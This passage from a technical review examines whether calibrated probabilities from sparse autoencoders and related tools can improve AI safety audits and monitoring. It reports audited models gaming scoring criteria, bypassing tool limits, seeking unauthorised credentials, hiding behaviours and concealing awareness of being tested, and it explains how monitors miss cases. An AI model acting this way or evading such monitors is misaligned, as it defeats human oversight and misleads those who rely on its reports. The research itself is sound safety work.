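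Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to 4,096 film-review sentences and an SAE for Pythia-70M. Of the 512 features with the highest average activation, it kept 129, about 25%, as relevant to sentiment at $q = 0.1$. A feature can miss the threshold because the sample is too small or because a near-duplicate already carries the same information, so the result doesn't justify Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The guarantee holds only on average over many repetitions, so more than 13 of these 129 features could be false. It also assumes that the copies reproduce the features' true distribution, but Enkhbayar built them from a Gaussian approximation, which is doubtful for features that are often exactly zero. Choosing the 512 most active features out of 32,768 also leaves out most of the rare ones.

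Knockoffs can help researchers choose which features to study, but they give no probability that a feature is active in a particular text.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, certify something else, namely whether an SAE's reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions. They replace the activation vector at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run as usual. They also restrict the SAE to a pool of features that were active on a separate set of texts. The original model's expected loss $R(M)$ then satisfies

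$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

where $R(h)$ is the loss with the restricted SAE in place, $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss that the unrestricted reconstruction causes, $\eta$ is the probability that a new text needs a feature outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. They estimate these terms on held-out text and add a margin for sampling error.

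The bound was informative for GPT-2, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B only in the sense that it was below the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that loss is 15.6 bits per token, a very low standard. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that the certificate does not cover the meaning of individual features. Two dictionaries that reconstruct equally well could get similar certificates even if they differ in which features are active.

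Conformal prediction is the most useful of the three for claims about concepts. *Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors* (2025) describes how it outputs a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a probability the user chooses. For deception, the set could be "deceptive", "not deceptive" or both, with "both" indicating uncertainty. Suppose we have 999 labelled texts and want 90% coverage. We measure how badly a classifier's score fits each text's true label and use the 900th smallest of these errors as a cutoff. For a new text, the set contains every label whose error is at or below the cutoff. This works with any classifier, even a poorly calibrated one.

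The guarantee requires the labelled texts and the new text to be exchangeable, so it fails if the type of text changes after deployment. It also holds only on average across all texts. If one text in 1,000 is deceptive, always answering "not deceptive" achieves 99.9% coverage and misses every deceptive text. Computing a separate cutoff from deceptive texts alone fixes this, but this requires enough labelled examples of deception. Like recalibration, conformal prediction cannot be applied directly to "feature 512 is active", because that claim has no labels outside simulations.

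### How reliable the benchmarks are

Most comparisons between SAEs use SAEBench, a collection of tests on real language models. None of its general quality scores measures calibration, and Chanin found that several are unreliable even for their intended purpose. He ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

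| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature probing, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Single-feature probing, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two tests have a worse problem. When they delete 500 features, their scores fall as the SAE trains, which would mean training makes SAEs worse. On synthetic data, the score for spurious correlation removal was negatively correlated with true quality when the test deleted many features. Chanin advises against using either test. These tests gave Baker and Li conflicting results on variational SAEs, so those results deserve little weight.

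Even the better tests have trouble distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL and two measures from the 113-dataset version of probing, one using a single feature and the other using five.

BeFOND's results on Gemma-2-2B came from these more reliable tests. Its lead of 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points on RAVEL is far larger than the noise. In single-feature probing, its lead exceeds the noise at the largest width (1.5 points) but not at the smallest (0.3 points). The noise thresholds leave out variation between training runs, so small differences are even less certain. Chanin is an author of both SynthSAEBench and the BeFOND paper, so an independent replication would be valuable. It could add a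 reliability diagram with little extra work, since SynthSAEBench records which features are on and BeFOND already outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each.

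## Using feature probabilities in a safety audit

A safety audit investigates an AI model for hidden or unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users or cheating on tasks. Auditors already use the activation strength of SAE features to choose which transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did) people should read. No published audit appears to use calibrated inclusion probabilities, so the case for them depends mostly on arithmetic and on results from other fields.

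### SAE features in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it generally. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes how Anthropic monitored it during training with an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. An automated pipeline compared contrasting texts to find features for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

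Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. It flagged a transcript if this maximum reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. A Claude-based pipeline then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

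This process found problems. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria. In another, a "security bypass" feature was active while the model got around the limits of its browser tools by opening an application finder and running commands from there. A third case was less clear. A bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it planned this. Emptying the files was a valid solution to the task, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore implied restrictions.

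A percentile cutoff controls the number of flags but not the number of missed cases. With a cutoff at the 99th percentile of the reference set, each feature flags about 1% of similar transcripts, however common the behaviour is. If the behaviour occurs in one transcript in 10,000, at most one flag in 100 is correct. If it occurs in 5% of transcripts, the cutoff misses at least four cases in five.

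Using the maximum also makes false alarms more likely in long transcripts. Suppose a feature exceeds the cutoff by chance at one token in 100,000, independently at each token. It then flags 1% of transcripts with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 100,000. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) mentions a recent Anthropic investigation of 481 million transcripts. Flagging 1% of them would produce 4.8 million flags for each feature.

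Even a feature that is certainly active may not predict bad behaviour. In one session, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched for login credentials it lacked permission to use. Anthropic then steered the model by adding the feature's direction to its activation vectors. Strong steering reduced the searching because the model more often identified the task as unsafe and refused. Subtracting the direction also reduced it, because the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the unsafe action and a negative judgement of it.

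### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much different tools help an automated auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Each behaviour has four versions, one for each combination of two methods of teaching the behaviour and two methods of training the model not to confess.

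The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the target model and usually had one other tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it made up to ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, where a helper model writes many prompts | 58.0% |
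| Asking the target to write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| These three tools without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target. White-box tools, which inspect or change a model's internal activations, helped mainly on the easier targets. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, the success rate averaged 46.9% across the five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone.

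The SAE tool showed the agent the top 50 features at each token of 50 generic prompts, after another language model had discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. Generic prompts are unlikely to trigger a behaviour that appears only in specific situations, so the relevant features might not have been active. Even perfectly calibrated probabilities would then have been close to zero and no more helpful than the SAE features.

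Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce accurate evidence without improving the agent's success. Some agents rarely used the tool, some could not separate signal from noise, and some failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Inclusion probabilities might help with the noise, but they would not make an agent use the tool or form the right hypothesis. Writing more varied prompts raised the success rate of text completion by more than 20 percentage points, and better confidence estimates seem unlikely to help as much.

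### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation vector in ordinary sentences, without a fixed dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector $h$ into a text $z$. The second, the reconstructor $R$, tries to recover the vector from that text alone. Training minimises the average of

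$$\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

using reinforcement learning for the verbaliser and ordinary regression for the reconstructor. The reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

NLAs helped Anthropic find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker, which led researchers to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had been left in their original languages. In a separate test on a deliberately misaligned model, agents with an NLA found the root cause of the misalignment more effectively than agents with baseline tools, and could do so without access to the data that had caused it.

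The main weakness of NLAs is confabulation, meaning that their descriptions contain false details. For example, a description may name a specific king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more likely to be true when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. Since the verbaliser samples its text at random, one could also run it many times and count how often a claim appears.

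That count would not be a calibrated probability. Training includes a KL penalty to keep the descriptions readable. If the penalty has weight $\beta$ and measures the distance from the verbaliser's starting version $q_0$, then the best possible verbaliser is

$$q(z \mid h) \propto q_0(z \mid h)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2}{\beta}\right)$$

This formula resembles Bayes' rule with $q_0$ as the prior and Gaussian noise. But $q_0$ already depends on $h$, so the formula uses the evidence in $h$ twice, much as BeFOND's rolling prior does. The penalty weight $\beta$ is a training setting, not an estimate of the noise. The frequency of a claim across samples would therefore need its own calibration test.

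Anthropic used a verbaliser to check whether Claude Mythos Preview recognised that it was being tested. In simulated audit conversations, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of this awareness, and in most cases the model did not mention it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In transcripts of real coding work, seven of about 2,700 turns showed such signs. If all seven were false alarms, and the same rate applied to the audits, false alarms would make up about 3% of the audit detections. But Anthropic warns that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes conversations than in these coding sessions.

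Nobody can check these detections against the truth, because a model's beliefs are not observable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead rewrote test conversations to be more realistic and found that measured awareness fell, as expected. This is good evidence that the measure tracks awareness, but it does not show how probable awareness is in any one conversation.

### Neurons and white-box monitoring

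Neurons are another alternative to a learned dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons in open models can detect harmful text without training. They chose each neuron by looking at the passages that activated it most and at its effects on the model's output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

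Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Such comparisons are harder with an SAE because its dictionary depends on the random seed. But a neuron's activation is a magnitude, like an SAE feature's, so it would also need calibrating before an auditor could read it as a probability.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from a long-term effort to break neural networks into understandable components towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so monitors that read only its text may miss more. Lindsey argues that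 this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitoring. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move towards practical problems, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains.

This change sets a demanding standard for Bayesian feature models. They must describe a network's activations better, and their probabilities must also help auditors find more problems or waste less time.

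### What calibrated probabilities could add

The table lists the main ways calibrated probabilities could help an audit. Most follow from probability theory, but they depend on assumptions that researchers have not yet tested on language model features.

| Use | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a review threshold from costs | Accurate probabilities well below 1% | Argued |
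| Correcting for a new base rate | Evidence that looks the same in both settings | Argued for features, though standard for classifiers |
| Combining evidence across tokens | Joint probabilities that account for dependence between tokens | Argued |
| Deciding when to gather more evidence | Calibrated probabilities and known error rates for the next test | Argued |
| Estimating how many features remain unseen | A prior that describes rare features well | Measured for genetic variants, argued for language models |

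### Choosing what to review

Suppose that missing a harmful transcript costs as much as 500 reviews, and that a review always recognises harm. Ignoring a transcript that is harmful with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $500p$ reviews, while reviewing it costs 1. Auditors should therefore review it whenever

$$p > \frac{1}{500} = 0.2\%$$

If reviewers recognise only 60% of harmful transcripts, a review is worth less, and the threshold rises to $1/(0.6 \times 500)$, or about 0.33%.

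These thresholds are far below 50%, so an SAE's on/off output could discard most of the cases that matter. Setting probabilities of 0.5 or below to zero, as Vafaii and colleagues did before scoring BeFOND, would do the same.

The threshold works only if small probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model assigns 0.1% to each of 100,000 transcripts when the true figure is 0.4%. The rule would leave them all unread and miss 400 harmful ones, a loss equivalent to 200,000 reviews, when reading them all would take only 100,000. Checking calibration in this range requires a lot of labelled data, about 8,000 cases to measure a rate of 0.2% to within 0.1 percentage points (two standard errors).

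A team that has a fixed number of reviews and is looking for only one kind of harm doesn't need calibration. It can review the highest-scoring transcripts, using any score that ranks them correctly. Calibration becomes useful when the team has to compare different kinds of harm. Suppose missing one harm is as bad as wasting 1,000 reviews, and missing another is as bad as wasting 100. If the first has a 1% chance of being present and the second has a 5% chance, the expected losses from ignoring them are equivalent to 10 and 5 reviews. The team should therefore look at the less likely harm first, but it could not work this out from the activation strengths of two different features.

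### Correcting for a new base rate

The base rate of a behaviour, which is how often it occurs in a given setting, can differ greatly between the calibration data and the audit data. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs when it tested three open models on three benchmarks, but other kinds of misbehaviour may occur only once in many thousands of conversations.

If a probability $p$ is correct at base rate $\pi$, the probability $p'$ at a new rate $\pi'$ follows from

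$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Evidence that gives a probability of 30% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about 4% at 1 in 10,000 and 99.8% at one half. Correcting for the base rate can also change which transcripts auditors should review. With the 0.2% threshold, they should review a transcript that has a probability of 1% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, but skip it at 1 in 10,000, where the probability falls to 0.1%.

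The formula assumes that only the base rate has changed. Deceptive and harmless transcripts must each produce the same distribution of evidence in the new setting as in the old one. If a newer model deceives in a different way, the evidence has changed and the correction no longer applies.

Auditors may not know the new base rate either, and estimating it is difficult when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 1% of harmless ones. If it flags 1.05% of new transcripts, the estimated base rate is $(0.0105 - 0.01)/(0.90 - 0.01)$, or about 1 in 1,800. But if the detector flags 1.05% of harmless transcripts rather than 1%, the estimate is zero.

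Changing the prior of one feature also changes the inclusion probabilities of features that overlap with it. In the earlier example with two atoms, each feature had a prior of 10% and an inclusion probability of 46%. Lowering the prior of feature 2 to 1% reduces its inclusion probability to 7%, which matches the formula. It also raises the inclusion probability of feature 1 to 80%, because feature 2 is now a less plausible explanation of the same activation vector. An auditor who corrects only the probability of feature 2 would leave feature 1 at 46% instead of 80%.

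### Combining tokens

An audit usually has to judge whole transcripts, while a feature model gives probabilities for single tokens. Suppose a feature has a 20% probability of being active at each of ten tokens. If the tokens are independent, the probability that it is active at least once is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

Suppose a feature has a 20% probability of being active at each of a transcript's ten tokens. The probability that it is active at least once is about 89% if its activity at each token is independent, and 20% if it must be active at all ten tokens or at none. The true value is probably in between. For example, if the feature's active episodes last ten tokens on average and its chance of switching on or off depends only on its current state, the probability is about 36%. Taking the highest probability in the transcript, as Anthropic did with activations, gives 20%, the lowest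 value possible.

The probability that the transcript involves a concept such as deception is a separate quantity, and assuming that tokens are independent can cause an even larger error in it. Suppose deception has a prior of 1% and the evidence at one token raises it to 20%. A second token with equally strong, independent evidence would raise it to 86%. If the second token only repeats the information in the first, the probability should stay at 20%. Neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so treating them as independent would make a monitor's probabilities far too extreme.

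The standard Indian buffet process and BeFOND would not solve this, because they treat tokens as independent given the dictionary and frequencies. Their joint probability for the ten tokens would therefore be 89%, whatever the true dependence between them. A model that links tokens, such as the distance-dependent Indian buffet process, could do better. Training and calibrating a classifier on whole transcripts would be simpler.

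### When to ask for more evidence

A monitor can abstain from deciding until it has more evidence. Suppose a second language model can read a transcript for a twentieth of the cost of a human review, and that it flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 5% of harmless ones. A miss again costs as much as 500 human reviews, and the current probability that the transcript is harmful is 0.5%.

| Action | Expected cost, in reviews |
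|---|---|
| Ignore the transcript | 2.50 |
| Send it straight to a person | 1.00 |
| Run the second model and review only if it raises a flag | 0.35 |

The second model saves money because it usually makes the human review unnecessary. If the initial probability of harm is 5%, however, running it would waste money, because even without a flag the probability would still be 0.55%, high enough to require a review. If the initial probability is 0.01%, a flag would raise it only to 0.18%, too low to require one. With these costs, the second model is worth running only for initial probabilities between about 0.02% and 1.8%.

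The best source of further evidence depends on the cause of the uncertainty. In the two-atom example, running the Gibbs sampler for longer would only confirm that each feature has a 46% probability. The auditor would need a new activation vector, for example from another layer or from a paraphrase of the prompt. If the uncertainty comes from the dictionary, a second dictionary may be more useful.

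Auditors already combine tools informally. When Anthropic's probe and verbaliser both flagged a transcript for evaluation awareness, the researchers were more confident that the awareness was real. Turning that judgement into a number would require knowing each tool's error rates and how often the two make the same mistakes.

### Estimating what the audit has not seen

All the uses so far would work with calibrated probabilities from any model. Only a nonparametric model adds an estimate of how many features remain unseen. The earlier formulas for the two-parameter and three-parameter Indian buffet processes give the expected number of new features at the next token. With the same settings as before ($\alpha = 50$ in both, $\beta = 1{,}000$ in the first, and $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ in the second), the average gap between new features is:

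| Tokens examined | Two-parameter process | Three-parameter process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 tokens | 18 tokens |
| 1 billion | 20,000 tokens | 560 tokens |

The two versions nearly agree after a million tokens, but after a billion the three-parameter version predicts new features about 36 times as often. An auditor who extrapolated from a million tokens could therefore be badly wrong, even if the prior had predicted the rate of new features well up to that point.

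The estimate can still help auditors judge how many features a sample misses. Under the two-parameter process, an audit of a million tokens would reveal about 345,000 features, and extending it to a billion tokens would reveal about 345,000 more, each of them rare.

Genetics provides the best evidence that such predictions can work. *More for Less* (Masoero, Camerlenghi and colleagues, 2022) used the three-parameter process to predict how many new genetic variants a follow-up study would find. Each person's genome corresponds to a token, and each variant to a feature. When the follow-up used the same sequencing method as the pilot study, the predictions were competitive with those of the best existing methods. Unlike those methods, the process could also predict the number of new variants if the sequencing method changed, so researchers could use it to choose between sequencing more people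 and sequencing each person more accurately.

Sequencing machines observe variants almost directly, whereas a feature model has to infer both the features and when they are active. Errors in that inference matter because estimates of unseen features depend heavily on the rarest features found. Alan Turing and I. J. Good's simple estimate of the rate of new features is the number of features seen exactly once divided by the number of tokens. In the earlier example of noise with the wrong shape, the model found about a million false features in a billion tokens, each active at one token. The estimate would then be about one new feature every 1,000 tokens, even if the model had already found every real one.

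With fixed parameters, the number of new features predicted by the Indian buffet process depends only on the number of tokens, not on how many features the model has already found. The data can affect this prediction only through the estimates of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so those estimates need testing. One could fit them on the first tenth of a set of documents, then compare the predicted number of new features in the rest with the actual number.

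An estimate of the number of unseen features counts harmless and dangerous features together. For a behaviour that auditors can already name, simpler statistics are enough. If a reliable detector finds no cases in a million randomly chosen transcripts, auditors can be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about 3 in a million transcripts. At that rate, a collection of 481 million transcripts could still contain about 1,400 cases.

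### Unusual inputs and missing features

Auditors look for unusual behaviour, often with unusual inputs, but researchers usually have to calibrate feature probabilities on ordinary text. As with rare features, the probabilities could be well calibrated overall but seriously wrong on the few unusual cases.

Unusual inputs can also raise a Bayesian model's confidence when they should lower it. In the earlier single-atom example, a component of 4 gave a rare feature an inclusion probability of 81%. If an unfamiliar input doubles the standard deviation of the noise, the correct probability is 2%, but a model that assumes ordinary noise would still give 81%.

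In AuditBench, tools that helped the auditing agent with easier targets often made it less successful on models trained more strongly not to confess. Calibration could fail similarly when a model's training has changed how it represents the behaviour. Anthropic avoided one cause of such changes by never using feature activations directly as a training signal. Training on them directly could have taught the model to hide them.

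A posterior also covers only the explanations that the model can express. If the dictionary has no atom for a behaviour, the model gives that behaviour no probability, and its probabilities for the other features can still look reasonable.

An audit could raise an alarm when a large part of an activation vector remains unexplained, but this test is weak in high dimensions. With 2,304 dimensions and noise of variance 1 in each, the squared length of the noise averages 2,304, with a standard deviation of 68. A feature of strength 8 that is missing from the dictionary would add only 64 on average, so it would look like an ordinary fluctuation. If the dictionary contained the right atom, the same feature would stand eight standard deviations above the noise and be almost impossible to miss.

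NLAs are less restricted because they can describe concepts outside a fixed list. Their descriptions can still leave out important information or include made-up details, so neither method can guarantee that an audit has covered everything.

### Comparison with supervised probes

A supervised probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activation vectors. The most common kind computes

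$$p = S(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $S$ is the logistic function. It needs 2,304 multiplications per token for Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 38 million for an SAE encoder with 16,384 atoms. Its usual training loss rewards accurate probabilities, and researchers can recalibrate it on further labelled data.

Vafaii and colleagues prove that one projection cannot give exact inclusion probabilities, but this does not rule out a calibrated probe. Calibration requires only that, for example, a behaviour occur in 30% of the cases where the probe gives it a probability of 30%. An exact posterior might give 10% for some of those cases and 50% for others, which would be more useful, but the probe's 30% would still be correct on average.

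Probes have a good record at detecting named concepts. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found a direction for reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple artificial code examples. It reports that its probes caught cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and that the probes worked well on data outside their training set. Shone and Dunlap found that trained classifiers usually beat neurons. In the earlier tests on Gemma-2-2B, simple classifiers were slightly more accurate on raw activations than on the output of a TopK SAE.

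Probes can also be unreliable. Anthropic trained one to detect evaluation awareness, using artificial prompts, some of which mentioned a test. Its results were noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's. The probe may have learned to recognise explicit mentions of tests, which would make it less useful for finding awareness that the model does not express.

A Bayesian feature model would be most useful for finding behaviours that nobody has thought to label. It could identify a candidate feature and estimate the probability that the feature is active in each transcript. These inclusion probabilities would help auditors choose which transcripts to read. Once auditors understand the behaviour, they could label those transcripts and train a probe on them, which would monitor the behaviour with much less compute. There appears to be no published test of whether inclusion probabilities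 make this search faster than SAE activations, neurons or NLAs do.
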